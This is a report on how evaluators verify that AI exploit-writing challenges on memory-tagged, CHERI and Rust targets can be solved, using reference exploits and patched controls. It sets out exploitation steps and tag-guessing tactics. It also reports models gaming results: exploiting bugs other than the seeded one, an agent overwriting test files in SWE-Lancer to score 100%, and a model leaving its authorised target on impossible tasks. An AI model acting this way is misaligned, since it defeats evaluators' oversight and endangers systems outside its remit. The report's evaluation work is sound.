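# How to establish that an AI exploit challenge on a memory-tagged, CHERI or Rust target can be solved

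## What makes an exploit challenge solvable, and why protected targets leave it in doubt

An exploit is an input, or a series of inputs, that uses a flaw in a program to do something its owner meant to forbid, such as reading another user's files or running the attacker's code. Evaluators test whether AI models can write exploits because the skill is useful both for defending software and for attacking it. The usual test is a *challenge*, which consists of a target program, a bug, a starting position for the attacker, a success condition and a budget. The bug is a *seeded bug*, meaning that the evaluator planted it in the target or restored it from an older version, and so knows about it in advance. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 such challenges, built from real vulnerabilities in everyday programs, in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and in the Linux kernel.

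A model's failure at a challenge shows a limit of the model only if the challenge can be solved. This is hard to know when the target has a strong *mitigation*, a protection that leaves a bug in place but makes it harder or impossible to exploit.

### From a bug to running code

Most of the bugs at issue are memory errors in programs written in C and C++, where the programmer has to keep track of memory. In a *buffer overflow*, the program writes past the end of a block of memory. In a *use-after-free*, it keeps using a block it has already freed, which may by then hold something else. The two families are about equally common. *Memory Tagging* (2022) cites a Google review of 912 serious bugs in the Chromium browser since 2015, of which about 33% were overflows and similar errors and about 36% were use-after-free and related errors.

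An attacker who has such a bug still needs several steps to exploit it. They must first find an input that reaches the faulty code and makes it misbehave, often by crashing. They must then gain some control over the misbehaviour, so that the bug gives them a *primitive*, a limited ability such as reading or writing memory at an address they choose. With good enough primitives, they can learn where things are in memory and change a value that determines what the processor runs next, and so achieve code execution.

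*EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits this path into 16 separately checked steps for 41 V8 bugs. The first two steps cover reaching the repaired lines of code, and the next three cover triggering the bug. Then come four primitives that work only inside V8's sandbox, which isolates the engine's own memory from the rest of the process, and five that work across the whole process. The last two steps are taking control of the processor and running code. The *grader*, the automatic check that decides whether a submission succeeded, tests a claimed reading primitive by hiding a random number in memory and checking whether the submission can return it. The eight publicly deployed models tested in spring 2026 routinely crashed the engine, but only GPT-5.5 ran code, and on only one bug. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, ran code on 18 of the 41.

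A crash proves little about whether a bug can be exploited, and the terms used in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) help explain why. In that paper's account, a program's designer has in mind a machine with a certain set of states, and a bug lets the real computer enter a "weird state" that has no counterpart in the design. The program's normal code then keeps working on this state, and the attacker's further inputs act as instructions to a computer that nobody meant to build. An exploit is a program for this accidental computer that breaks one of the original security rules. To cause a crash, an input only has to put the machine into a weird state, but an exploit also requires the accidental computer to have useful instructions, which depends on what happens to be in memory and what the code does with it next. For instance, a bug that always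 makes the program read from address zero will crash it every time on most systems and may never give the attacker anything more.

A weak crash can also make a solvable challenge look unsolvable. In one of Wang and colleagues' challenges, the supplied input crashed only a debugging build of V8 and produced a harmless error message on the release build. GPT-5.4 found a variation that read memory out of bounds and used it to reach code execution. The same model did not repeat this when the standard defences were switched back on.

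### Memory tagging, CHERI and Rust

*Memory tagging* is a feature of Arm processors called the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE). *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne® Processors* (Kaushik, Madhav et al., 2025) describes the mechanism. The processor divides memory into 16-byte pieces. The allocator, the software that hands out blocks of memory, puts a 4-bit tag (one of 16 values) on each piece and the same tag in the spare upper bits of the pointer to it. The hardware compares the two tags at every access. In synchronous mode, a mismatch stops the access before it takes effect; in asynchronous mode, the access goes through and the processor records the mismatch for software to check later. An overflow into the next block always fails in synchronous mode if the allocator gave the two blocks different tags. Protection against use-after-free is probabilistic. The allocator can retag a block when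 the program frees it, so that the old pointer no longer matches, but an attacker still has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing the required tag. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) describes a stronger version for the iPhone 17 that combines an enhanced form of tagging with hardened allocators. Even there, an overflow that stays inside one allocation can get past the protection.

On a machine that uses CHERI, which the University of Cambridge and SRI International began in 2010, every pointer is a *CHERI capability*. It holds an address, the bounds of the memory it may touch, the permissions it grants, and a validity bit that ordinary data writes cannot forge. *CHERI C/C++ Programming Guide* (Watson, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) explains that a program may narrow a capability's bounds but never widen them, and that overwriting part of a capability with plain data clears its validity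 bit. An ordinary overflow therefore causes a hardware fault before it can touch another allocation. In *Two Stories for "What is CHERI?"*, the same buggy program runs to completion on the OpenBSD operating system but stops with a bounds fault on a CHERI machine.

CHERI's protection against use-after-free depends on the software around it. Where the system supports it, the allocator holds freed memory back until a sweep has disabled every old pointer to it. Before that sweep, an old pointer may still work, but only on memory that has not been given to anyone else. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025), a study of 15 teams that moved defence software to a CHERI board, states that CHERI gives no such protection. The current web edition of Watson and colleagues' guide lists it for ordinary programs on CheriBSD, the CHERI version of FreeBSD, and for the small CHERIoT microcontrollers, but not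 for the CheriBSD kernel. The guide is newer and more specific, so it is the safer source to rely on. Because the protection varies between these systems, "a CHERI target" is too loose a description for judging whether a challenge can be solved.

Rust is a programming language that provides most of its protection before the program runs. Android has used it since 2021, according to Consumer Reports' *Apple's New iPhone Memory Protections Safeguard Devices Against Sophisticated Attacks*. The Rust compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could use the memory after its release, so an ordinary use-after-free does not compile. The compiled program checks for overflows as it runs, and an index beyond the end of an array makes it stop in an orderly way, called a panic. The exception is *unsafe Rust*, marked parts of the source where the programmer may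 handle raw pointers and the compiler does not enforce memory safety. Both kinds of error can occur there, and an evaluator who wants a seeded memory bug in a Rust target will generally have to put it in unsafe Rust or in a C library the program calls.

### Solvable on what terms

A challenge is *solvable* if at least one exploit of the seeded bug meets the success condition within the stated rules and budget. Whether one does depends on the exact build of the target, the attacker's starting position, the success condition, the number of attempts and the time allowed. If a protection is probabilistic, the success condition also has to state how reliable an exploit must be. A single guess at a memory tag succeeds about 6% of the time, but if the target restarts with fresh tags after every fault, 47 guesses raise the chance of at least one correct guess above 95%.

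An invented server is written in C and runs without any of the three protections. When a logged-in user sends it a name, it copies exactly 40 bytes of the message into a 32-byte block. The last eight bytes land in the next block, which is that user's account record. Two overwrite a check number that the server chose at random when it was installed, one overwrites the mark that makes a user an administrator, and the other five overwrite counters. A wrong check number crashes the server, which restarts a second later with the number unchanged. The success condition is an exploit that reads a file only administrators may open and works at least nine times in ten. The attacker has an ordinary account, unlimited attempts and 24 hours.

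This challenge is solvable because an attacker who tries one check number a second can try all 65,536 possible numbers in a little over 18 hours. The next example changes only one of the five terms.

| Term | Changed to | Why no exploit is left |
|---|---|---|
| Target build | Synchronous memory tagging, with different tags on neighbouring blocks | The processor stops the copy at the edge of the block, and the account record stays as it was |
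| Starting position | No account | The server takes names only from logged-in users, so the attacker never reaches the bug |
| Success condition | Run code of the attacker's choosing | The eight stray bytes touch no pointer, and administrators of this server cannot run commands |
| Attempts | 1,000 | The chance of hitting the check number is 1.5%, far short of nine in ten |
| Time | Two hours | 7,200 guesses give a chance of 11% |

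Whether a challenge can be solved depends as much on the details of the program and its settings as on the type of protection. If the programmer had put the name and the administrator mark in one block, they would share a tag and memory tagging would allow the copy. With separate blocks but tagging in asynchronous mode, the write would take effect before the mismatch was reported, so it would again be unclear whether the challenge could be solved.

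The time limit also restricts both how long an exploit can run and how long the solver has to devise it. An exploit that takes 18 hours to run cannot succeed within a two-hour limit, whoever writes it. If an exploit runs in a second but would take an expert a month to devise, the same limit makes the challenge very hard but not impossible.

Published benchmarks show how much solvability depends on the build in particular. Many of Wang and colleagues' targets came from a bug-hunting service that compiles programs with sanitizers, which abort the program at its first memory error. Nobody could have exploited those builds, so the team rebuilt every one without sanitizers. Lee and Brumley froze the operating system image, the V8 source and all of its dependencies at fixed versions, because an exploit that works today may fail after an update.

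### Why failure proves so little

Producing one exploit is enough to show that a challenge is solvable, but showing that it is impossible requires ruling out every exploit anyone could write, including those that depend on a trick nobody has thought of.

The two-hour version of the invented server shows how easily the second kind of claim can be wrong. Suppose the server copies as many bytes as the user sends, up to 40, but the evaluator assumed it always copies 40. The attacker can then overwrite only the first byte of the check number, guess again whenever the server crashes, and do the same for the second byte once the first is right. This takes at most 512 attempts, or less than nine minutes. An evaluator who calculated that the attack could take 65,536 attempts and declared the challenge impossible would be wrong, and testing a hundred models that all failed would not have exposed the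 mistake.

Dullien analysed two versions of a toy program that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret. The attacker can stop the program once and flip any one bit of memory outside the processor's registers. Dullien proved the linked-list version exploitable by listing the steps that extract another user's secret. To prove the array version unexploitable, he had to classify every change that a flipped bit could make, then show for each that an attacker without the bit flip could do as well with at most 10,000 extra messages. That proof covers only a tiny program and one kind of corruption, and Dullien calls statements of non-exploitability "supremely difficult" for complex systems.

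Proving a challenge solvable is easier than proving it unsolvable, but the exploit still has to use the seeded bug. Mythos Preview captured the hidden flag, a secret string that serves as evidence of a break-in, in 226 of Wang and colleagues' challenges, but in 69 of those it used a route other than the seeded bug. The standard safeguard is to test the exploit on a *patched control*, the same target with the seeded bug fixed. An exploit that still works there doesn't show that the seeded bug can be exploited.

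In the same benchmark, Mythos Preview solved 157 challenges in two-hour runs with defences off. All the models together, including six-hour runs by two of them, solved 239. Mythos Preview therefore failed on at least 82 bugs that another model, or the same model with more time, could exploit. The runs don't show whether the other 659 challenges can be solved, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some may be bugs "where success is impossible". Switching on the standard defences cut Mythos Preview's solves in everyday programs from 107 to 25. The defences may have made the remaining bugs impossible to exploit, or they may have left only exploits that the model could not find.

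On ordinary software, experience lets an evaluator presume that a bug can be exploited. Dullien holds that most bugs can be, given enough time to prepare. Memory tagging and CHERI weaken that presumption because they are designed to stop the program at the bad access, before the attacker gains a primitive, and safe Rust prevents many of the bugs from arising. Apple says its attack team could not rebuild any of the earlier iPhone exploit chains it tried against Memory Integrity Enforcement. Failure by specialists with years to work is stronger evidence that a target can't be exploited than failure by a model with two hours, but this report comes from the product's maker and doesn't rule out some other exploit.

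Evaluators can respond to this doubt in three ways. They can require a *reference exploit*, a working exploit they already have, before including a challenge in the test. They can accept *unverified challenges*, for which nobody has yet shown a working exploit under the exact configuration, and draw conclusions only from those that models solve. Or they can work out what the seeded bug would let an attacker do and whether the hardware or the compiler rules it out.

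## The case for requiring a working reference exploit

The strictest of these responses is to count a challenge only once someone has solved it in the exact configuration the model will face. One argument for this rule is that a working exploit leaves little to dispute, because sceptics can run it themselves instead of relying on someone's reasoning about what the hardware permits.

A working exploit also tests the parts of a challenge that have nothing to do with the bug. The server has to start, the attacker has to be able to reach it over the network, the secret file has to be in place, and the grader has to recognise a success. If any of these is broken, every model fails. On an ordinary target, a row of failures on an easy bug would look suspicious. On a target with memory tagging or CHERI, the evaluator can plausibly attribute the failures to the protection, so a simple setup fault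 can go unnoticed for as long as the test is in use.

Such faults are common. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used tests of AI agents, most of them outside security. Seven had flaws that made some tasks impossible or let an agent pass without the skill being tested. In OSWorld, a test of general computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks broke because the websites changed and no longer matched what the grader checked for. This lowered one leading agent's measured success rate on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

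The rule matters most where people will treat a low score as reassurance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before their release and mainly reports pass rates. Its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* warns that evaluators can learn less from a pass rate when software bugs affect whether a task can be solved. When a model fails a challenge, its score drops by the same amount whether the challenge was impossible or an expert had solved it in a day.

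### From proofs of vulnerability to solution scripts

The practice is older than AI models that can write exploits. From 2014 to 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which automated systems had to find, prove and repair bugs in unfamiliar programs. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, teams at the June 2015 qualifying event had 24 hours to work on 131 purpose-built challenges. Contractors wrote the programs and planted the bugs.

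The Cyber Grand Challenge's *Submitting a Challenge Binary*, the instructions to these contractors for the final, required at least one "proof of vulnerability" for every planted bug. The contractors also had to write the source code so that a switch could remove each bug separately, which gave the organisers a patched build for comparison. The organisers checked that each proof worked on the vulnerable build and failed on the patched one. They also tested the program's normal functions on both builds, tried existing analysis tools on each challenge, and promised an independent evaluation of every submission.

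The standard of proof became stricter during the contest. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) reports that challenge authors had to demonstrate that each bug was exploitable, but at the qualifying event a proof was only an input that crashed the program. The final accepted two kinds of proof. One was a crash that left agreed values in the instruction pointer, which determines what the processor runs next, and in one other register. This stood in for running the attacker's code. The other, which stood in for stealing a secret, was a leak of four consecutive bytes from a page of random data that changed whenever the program started.

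A crash on a protected target often means that the protection worked, so a definition of the qualifying event that accepts any crash would be useless. An evaluator using it would count blocked attacks as successful exploits.

In Google's kernelCTF, the exploit exists before anyone makes a challenge from the bug. Google (2023) launched kernelCTF to pay outside researchers for exploits of the Linux kernel, partly to learn how well its own experimental mitigations work. To earn a reward under an early version of the rules, a researcher had to steal a flag from a live target and then publish the exploit's source code, a compiled copy and a step-by-step explanation. On the target with experimental mitigations, the exploit also had to clearly bypass them, so an exploit of a buffer overflow did not qualify if the mitigation addressed use-after-free but not overflows. Wang and colleagues later built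 some of ExploitGym's kernel challenges from these exploits, reducing each one to an input that only triggers the bug.

*Cybench* brought the requirement to tests of AI models. In it, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected 40 tasks from four hacking competitions. They explain that many challenges in circulation cannot be built or solved because they depend on so many files and servers. They therefore added a solution script to every task and set up an automated service to check that the scripts work. A separate probe checks that each task's server is running and reachable. Human teams had already solved the original tasks in competition, but the scripts were still needed to show that the copies could be solved.

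The UK AI Security Institute built a similar check into *Inspect Cyber* (2025), its software for cyber evaluations. The institute's guidance for the software, *Configuration Validation*, calls solvability the "most important check" before an evaluation starts. A built-in function runs the solution script in place of a model and scores the result as usual, and any score below perfect points to a fault in the setup. The guidance gives the example of a change to Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, which made many evaluations impossible to solve. Developers who reran their solutions automatically would have noticed early, while others might have found out only when they ran the full evaluation.

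This is advice, and evaluators can ignore it. The UK AI Security Institute's own adaptation of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, *Cybench*, describes a solution version "for each challenge (that has one)", so some tasks may no longer come with a script. Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist is milder still. It holds that a task should be solvable if and only if the agent has the skill under test, but it says only that an automatic solver "can help" to demonstrate a correct setup. DARPA could demand an exploit for every bug because it was paying the authors. A strict rule for AI evaluations would return to DARPA's older standard, which most recent guidance recommends but does not enforce.

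### Freezing the target and writing the exploit

A full check of a protected target can combine the strictest parts of these practices. In a changed version of the invented server, synchronous memory tagging is on and the 32-byte name sits in the same block as the account record. The eight stray bytes stay inside that block, so the tags match, and an attacker can still become an administrator by trying all 65,536 check numbers.

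The evaluator first freezes the compiled program, its libraries, the operating system, the firmware and the protection settings, because a change to any of them could change the outcome. Zhu and colleagues likewise recommend freezing the whole environment when a benchmark is released. But a list of settings doesn't show that the protection works. The processor may have memory tagging switched on while the allocator gives every block the same tag, which would let an overflow into the next block pass. To rule this out, the evaluator can run a small program that deliberately makes a forbidden access, with the same allocator and settings as the target, and confirm that the hardware stops it. Repeating this check immediately before each attempt catches an exploit that works only because the protection is off.

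Next, someone writes an exploit that starts from the seeded bug. They may study the target with a debugger, or practise on a copy without the protection, as long as the finished exploit needs neither. The exploit also should not contain anything the model has no way to learn. The UK AI Security Institute likewise advises authors, in its guidance, to keep privileged knowledge of the evaluation out of their solution scripts.

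For example, the invented server's author installed it and can look up the check number. An exploit with that number written into it would open the secret file in about a second, but it would only prove that the attack works for someone who already has the number. A two-hour limit leaves a real attacker too little time to guess the number, so under that limit the author's exploit would make an unsolvable challenge look solvable.

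The evaluator then runs the exploit under the same conditions as the model, with the same user account, network connection, tools, number of attempts and time limit, and sends the result to the same grader. An exploit that works on the evaluator's own machine may fail in the model's environment because a firewall blocks a port or a library is missing. It may also be too slow. If each restart of the invented server took two seconds instead of one, trying every number would take more than 36 hours, which exceeds the 24-hour limit.

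After this run, the evaluator has to remove the exploit from the environment. Zhu and colleagues advise keeping agents away from the answers. They report that SWE-Lancer, a test of programming skill, kept its test files in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100% without doing any of the tasks.

### Repeat runs and the patched control

A reference exploit that works once may have succeeded by luck. An exploit that has to guess a single memory tag usually fails, but an evaluator who runs it ten times has a 48% chance of seeing it work at least once. Whether such an unreliable exploit is good enough depends on the challenge's success condition. LegitBS (2016), the organisers of a hacking contest that used Cyber Grand Challenge-style proofs, let a team with an unreliable exploit run it ten times per round. Under the early kernelCTF rules,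 Google paid a bonus for exploits that worked in at least 90% of runs. On the target with experimental mitigations, it rejected exploits that worked in less than 70% of runs, because one of those mitigations, like memory tagging, depends partly on chance.

Ten runs are too few to check a success rate such as 90%, because an exploit that works 70% of the time will succeed in at least nine of them about 15% of the time. If an exploit succeeds 29 times in a row, the evaluator can reject any true rate below 90% with 95% confidence, since an exploit that works exactly 90% of the time would do this less than 5% of the time.

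These runs also have to be independent. For the invented server, 29 runs could take 22 days one after another, but would finish in under a day on 29 copies side by side. Each copy needs a newly chosen check number and newly assigned tags. If the evaluator starts them all from one saved snapshot, a lucky value in that snapshot will help every run, and the 29 successes will provide little more evidence than one.

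The evaluator also runs the exploit on the patched control, where the server copies at most 32 bytes, to check that the exploit depends on the overflow. Repeated runs on the unpatched server can't show this. For example, the server might also have a forgotten backup command that lets any user read any file, and an author could build the exploit around that command without realising that the exploit no longer needs the overflow. The exploit would still work on the patched control, so the evaluator would reject it.

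*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied this comparison to 1,507 known bugs. AI agents tried to reproduce each bug, and an attempt counted only if it crashed the version before the patch and did not crash the version after it. The agents sometimes triggered other bugs by accident, and the team found 10 unreported vulnerabilities by analysing those cases. In a later run of the same tasks, reported in the UK AI Security Institute's *CyberGym*, GPT-4.1 reproduced the intended bug in 11.6% of tasks and produced an input that also affected the fixed version in 3.1%. These inputs only had to trigger a bug, not exploit it, but an exploit author can also use a bug other than the intended one.

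The patched control can lead an evaluator to reject a genuine exploit or accept one that uses an unrelated bug. Wang, Shi and colleagues also found 17 patches that had not fully fixed their bugs. With such a patch, a genuine exploit of the seeded bug may still work on the control, and the evaluator will wrongly reject it. Wrongly accepting an exploit is harder to notice. A patch that adds code can move other parts of the program to new addresses, and an exploit of an unrelated bug that relies on the old addresses will then fail on the control and appear genuine. The smallest patch is the safest. In the invented server, it changes one number from 40 to 32 and moves nothing. The evaluator can also trace a successful run to confirm that it passes through the faulty copy and depends on the bytes written there.

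The control is only meaningful if the patched program works normally, which is why the Cyber Grand Challenge's organisers tested ordinary functions on both builds. If a patched server fails to start, any exploit will fail against it and look genuine. The control also exposes a faulty grader, since one that still reports success after the exploit has failed is checking the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues found a fault of this kind in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites. To detect one type of database attack, the grader checked the database's log for a delay command but did not check that the database had run it, which inflated measured success by 32.5%.

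### A solver who did not plant the bug

The person who seeded the bug may also have written the reference exploit. That person knows which line is wrong and may have chosen the bug with an attack already in mind. Critics of reference exploits can fairly object that this makes a challenge look easier than it is. An exploit that took its writer an afternoon might take an outsider a month, and a model that fails would seem weaker than it is.

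The objection affects estimates of difficulty but not the finding that the challenge is solvable, because an exploit that works without privileged knowledge does so whoever wrote it. The need for a fair difficulty estimate and the risk of privileged knowledge are both good reasons to have a second person solve the challenge. This solver receives exactly what the model will receive, does not talk to the author, and records the hours spent. They may discover that the description omits a necessary detail, or that the author relied on a file the model cannot see. *Cybench* had independent solvers from the start, because the competition teams had not written the tasks they solved.

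If the second solver fails, the evaluator should check whether the author knew something they did not pass on. If not, the challenge is still solvable, and the failure is a sign that it is hard. Zhu and colleagues also suggest looking for odd results in pilot runs. If agents keep failing at tasks labelled "easy", those tasks may be impossible. This check only works if the labels are reliable, and a label is most likely to be wrong when it comes from the author alone.

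The last step is to rerun the reference exploit after every rebuild. Suppose a developer tidies the invented server's code and gives the account record its own block. The faulty copy is still there, and an evaluator who inspects only that line will see no difference, but memory tagging now stops the copy and the challenge can't be solved. Moving a challenge to another system carries the same risk. According to the documentation of *cb-multios*, a project that adapts the Cyber Grand Challenge programs to ordinary operating systems, the original proofs crash the unpatched versions "in many cases", which is less than the contest required on its own system. KAIST Hacking Lab's *One shot, Triple kill* describes the first kernelCTF entry to defeat all three of Google's targets with a single bug, and explains how the team built the exploit for each target.

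A failed rerun does not prove that the new build is safe, because the exploit may only need a corrected address, which would take an hour to fix. Under the strict rule, the challenge stays out of the count until someone has fixed the exploit and repeated the other checks.

### How hard the route is to find

A reference exploit that passes every check proves only that at least one attack on the seeded bug works on this build and within these limits. Other attacks may also work, so a model's exploit does not have to resemble the reference to be valid. The Cyber Grand Challenge's instructions warned authors that a bug suited to one kind of proof might also allow the other kind. The reference also does not show how long someone would need to find a working attack without help.

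Evaluators have measured this difficulty in several ways. DARPA's contractors had to rate each bug as easy, medium or hard to discover, to prove and to fix, though their instructions described these ratings as subjective. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous cyber skills, published its own scoring system in *Introducing SOLVE*. Zhang and colleagues used the time the first human team took to solve each task in competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. These times predicted the models' results well. Without hints, none of the eight models Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 solved a task that had taken the first team longer than 11 minutes.

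A single exploit does not show how difficult a challenge is. That is a reason to record more about the challenge, but it does not justify admitting challenges that nobody has solved. An impossible challenge has no difficulty to measure. For a solvable one, the time the second solver took helps to interpret a model's failure. If that solver needed three hours and the model had a day, the failure is informative. If the solver needed three weeks and the model had two hours, the failure shows little more than that the model cannot work many times faster than an expert.

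## The case for admitting unverified challenges and counting solves

Evaluators can instead include bugs that no one has yet exploited, and draw conclusions only from the challenges that some model solves. The main advantage is scale, because bug-hunting services keep producing inputs that crash real programs, and an evaluator can turn one into a challenge far faster than an expert can write an exploit for it. Wang and colleagues have no known exploit for many of their 898 challenges, which they attribute to the "extreme difficulty of exploitation".

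Requiring a reference exploit also limits the test to what its writers can do. A bug they can't exploit is never included, so the test can't show that a model has overtaken them. This is already a practical concern. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a V8 bug that Mythos Preview exploited almost every time, using a plan that human experts had dismissed as too complex. Bugcrowd, the company where Brumley works, credits the same model with the first exploit of one V8 bug on x86-64, the processor type in most PCs, so in that case the proof of solvability came from a model.

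A solution that nobody has written cannot leak into training data. Wang and colleagues consider the shortage of complete solutions a partial safeguard against models that succeed from memory. An evaluator could get the same protection by keeping reference exploits private, which weakens this argument. The argument is stronger for very new bugs. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test built from bugs of the previous three months, because older ones might have appeared in the model's training data. Waiting for experts to exploit each bug would have made the bugs older by the time of the test.

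Finally, a solve is sound evidence even if other challenges in the test are impossible. Impossible challenges only undermine conclusions drawn from failures. If 500 of the 898 bugs were impossible to exploit, a working exploit for one of the others would still be real. Two models tested on the same bugs would also lose the same points to the impossible ones, so their ranking would not change.

### A trigger for every bug

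ExploitGym has 898 challenges, of which 520 come from 161 everyday software projects, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues required every challenge to have an input that triggers its bug. For most of the everyday programs, a bug-hunting service had already recorded one. Where people had found the bug another way, such as by reading the code, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the input and the team checked it by hand. For V8, the team took inputs from bug reports and the tests that came with the fixes, ran them on the vulnerable version, and kept 185 of 403 candidates. The kernel bugs came from kernelCTF and syzbot, Google's automated kernel tester.

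This screening confirms that the bug is present and an attacker can reach it, but not that an attacker can gain anything from it. The kernelCTF bugs are the exception, since they came with exploits that had worked on Google's targets. An evaluator would still have to rerun those exploits under ExploitGym's restrictions before calling the challenges verified.

The source of a bug also seems to matter, since models did better on V8 challenges whose bugs people had reported than on those whose bugs an automated tester had found. Wang and colleagues explain that automated finds are often shallow or hard to exploit directly. If so, part of the low success rate is due to the bugs rather than the models.

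The model receives the source code, the compiled program, the trigger and a short description, but not the patch. It attacks a separate copy of the target, which holds a freshly generated flag that an ordinary user cannot access. The team removed the file-reading commands from V8's test program and left out some script interpreters because they can already run system commands. Otherwise, a model could have captured the flag without exploiting a memory error.

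### What a captured flag proves

A captured flag proves that the model ran code with privileges it should not have had, by whatever route. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 157 of them through the seeded bug, while GPT-5.5 captured 210, only 120 of them through the seeded bug. The two models look almost equal by total flags but clearly different when an evaluator counts only exploits of the seeded bug.

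Usually the model had come across a more useful flaw near the seeded one. In rarer runs, it decided that the seeded bug was not exploitable and searched the program for another. Those runs are the most misleading about solvability, because an evaluator who counts flags would record the challenge as solvable even though the seeded bug may not be exploitable.

To separate the two kinds of success, Wang and colleagues had two AI judges read the record of each run and the exploit, and asked people to settle disagreements. They tested the judges on 58 runs that two of the authors had labelled by hand. The judge based on GPT-5.5 matched all 58 labels. The one based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56, and in the other two runs it accepted an exploit of the wrong bug.

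The team used only the second judge for Mythos Preview's own runs. That judge had wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that used a bug other than the intended one. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would also have used another bug, though two mistakes are too few for a reliable estimate.

The judges also had to reject a run that merely reproduced a known public exploit. This makes sense in a test of skill, but a copied exploit of the seeded bug still proves that the bug can be exploited. An evaluator who wants to learn about solvability should therefore separately record what the model achieved and which challenges now have a working exploit.

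Entries in the second record should pass the same checks as a human's reference exploit, including repeat runs and the patched control. Once a model's exploit passes, the challenge is verified, so later failures at it become informative, as do earlier failures under the same conditions.

Admitting impossible challenges also creates a safety risk. A model with nothing left to try on the target may attack something else. OpenAI tested whether models leave the authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, in a note dated 9 September, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Evaluators who use unverified challenges therefore need strong isolation around the target.

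### More time, more solves

In the two-hour runs with defences off, Mythos Preview solved 157 challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 120, GPT-5.4 solved 54, and the other four models solved at most 15 each. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both solved 91 of the same challenges. The other five models added only four that neither had solved, bringing the total to 190 different challenges.

Six-hour runs by Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 raised the total to 239. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after its first half hour, so nearly all of the 49 extra solves must have come from Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's count was still rising well past two hours and had not clearly levelled off. If the team had stopped at two hours, those 49 challenges would have looked no different from impossible ones.

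Each run was also a single attempt, and some failures had little to do with the bug. GPT-5.4 refused 36 times on safety grounds. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the bug impossible to exploit, which may have been correct for some bugs.

### The same bugs with defences on

Wang and colleagues then reran the solved challenges with standard defences. For everyday programs, they used randomised memory addresses and stack canaries, which are secret values that reveal when an overflow has damaged a function's return address. For V8, they used randomised addresses and the sandbox. For the kernel, they randomised its address and stopped ordinary users from creating user namespaces, which give a process extra powers inside a confined environment and expose more kernel code to it. The table gives the solves without and with these defences, as of May 2026.

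| Model | Everyday programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

The other four models solved nothing with the defences on. Wang and colleagues report 37 solves that still worked with the defences on in everyday programs, 20 in V8 and 12 in the kernel. These figures equal the sums of the models' separate counts, so they include a challenge twice if two models solved it. Between 50 and 69 different challenges therefore have a proven exploit under defences.

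With defences on, Mythos Preview lost 112 of its 157 solves. Those 112 challenges can be solved with defences off, but whether they can be solved with defences on is unknown. GPT-5.4 lost its exploit of the V8 bug that crashed only a debugging build because address randomisation kept it from working out where things were in memory and sandboxing blocked two later steps. Another exploit of the same bug might not need those steps.

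The model may also have failed by chance. On the V8 bugs that Mythos Preview exploited in Lee and Brumley's test, it typically succeeded in two attempts out of three, so a rerun would probably lose some solves even if nothing had changed. An evaluator could find out how many by repeating the same challenges with defences off and comparing the losses.

A few of the lost kernel challenges may be easier to settle. If an attacker can reach the faulty code only from a user namespace, forbidding user namespaces makes the bug unreachable. An evaluator can test this by running the original trigger with the defences on. If it no longer triggers the bug, the restriction may be blocking access to the faulty code, but someone still has to check the code for another way to reach it.

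### The bugs that no model finished

ExploitBench is smaller and stricter, with 41 V8 bugs tested on standard release builds with every deployed defence on, including the sandbox. In Lee and Brumley's main test, each model had three attempts per bug and up to 300 turns per attempt, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one tool call. The model also received the patch and both the vulnerable and fixed builds.

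OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* calls this task harder than ExploitGym because of the extra protections. Yet Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs (44%), compared with 38 of 185 V8 bugs (21%) in ExploitGym with the defences off. The patch and the extra attempts would have helped, and write-ups of the ExploitBench bugs were already public. ExploitGym may also contain more V8 bugs that nobody could exploit.

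Lee and Brumley take Mythos Preview's 18 complete exploits as proof that the other models' stall is not "an artifact of an impossible benchmark". They are right about those 18 bugs, because Mythos Preview exploited them with the same tools and number of turns as the public models had. The 18 exploits also show that the shared parts of the test, such as the grader and the test program, work.

The argument does not extend to the other 23 bugs. Mythos Preview gained a primitive inside V8's sandbox on 35 bugs but gained one outside it on only 21, so on at least 14 bugs it stopped at the same barrier as four of the eight public models. Lee and Brumley put its rate of getting past the sandbox at close to 100%, but they calculated that rate only over the 21 bugs where it had already done so, so it gives no information about the rest.

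They also note that the failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit, and infer that the models lacked the necessary reasoning rather than time. This is a reasonable inference for a bug that another model exploited. But a model would also run out of approaches to try at some arbitrary point on an unexploitable bug, so we can't use the pattern to tell the two cases apart.

Three failed attempts are weak evidence that a bug can't be exploited, as a second set of runs shows. In these runs, the test program occasionally prompted the models to keep going or wrap up, and Mythos Preview achieved code execution with 16 bugs. Cheng and colleagues count 21 across both sets, so the model must have solved 13 bugs in both, five only without the prompts and three only with them.

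### What partial credit settles

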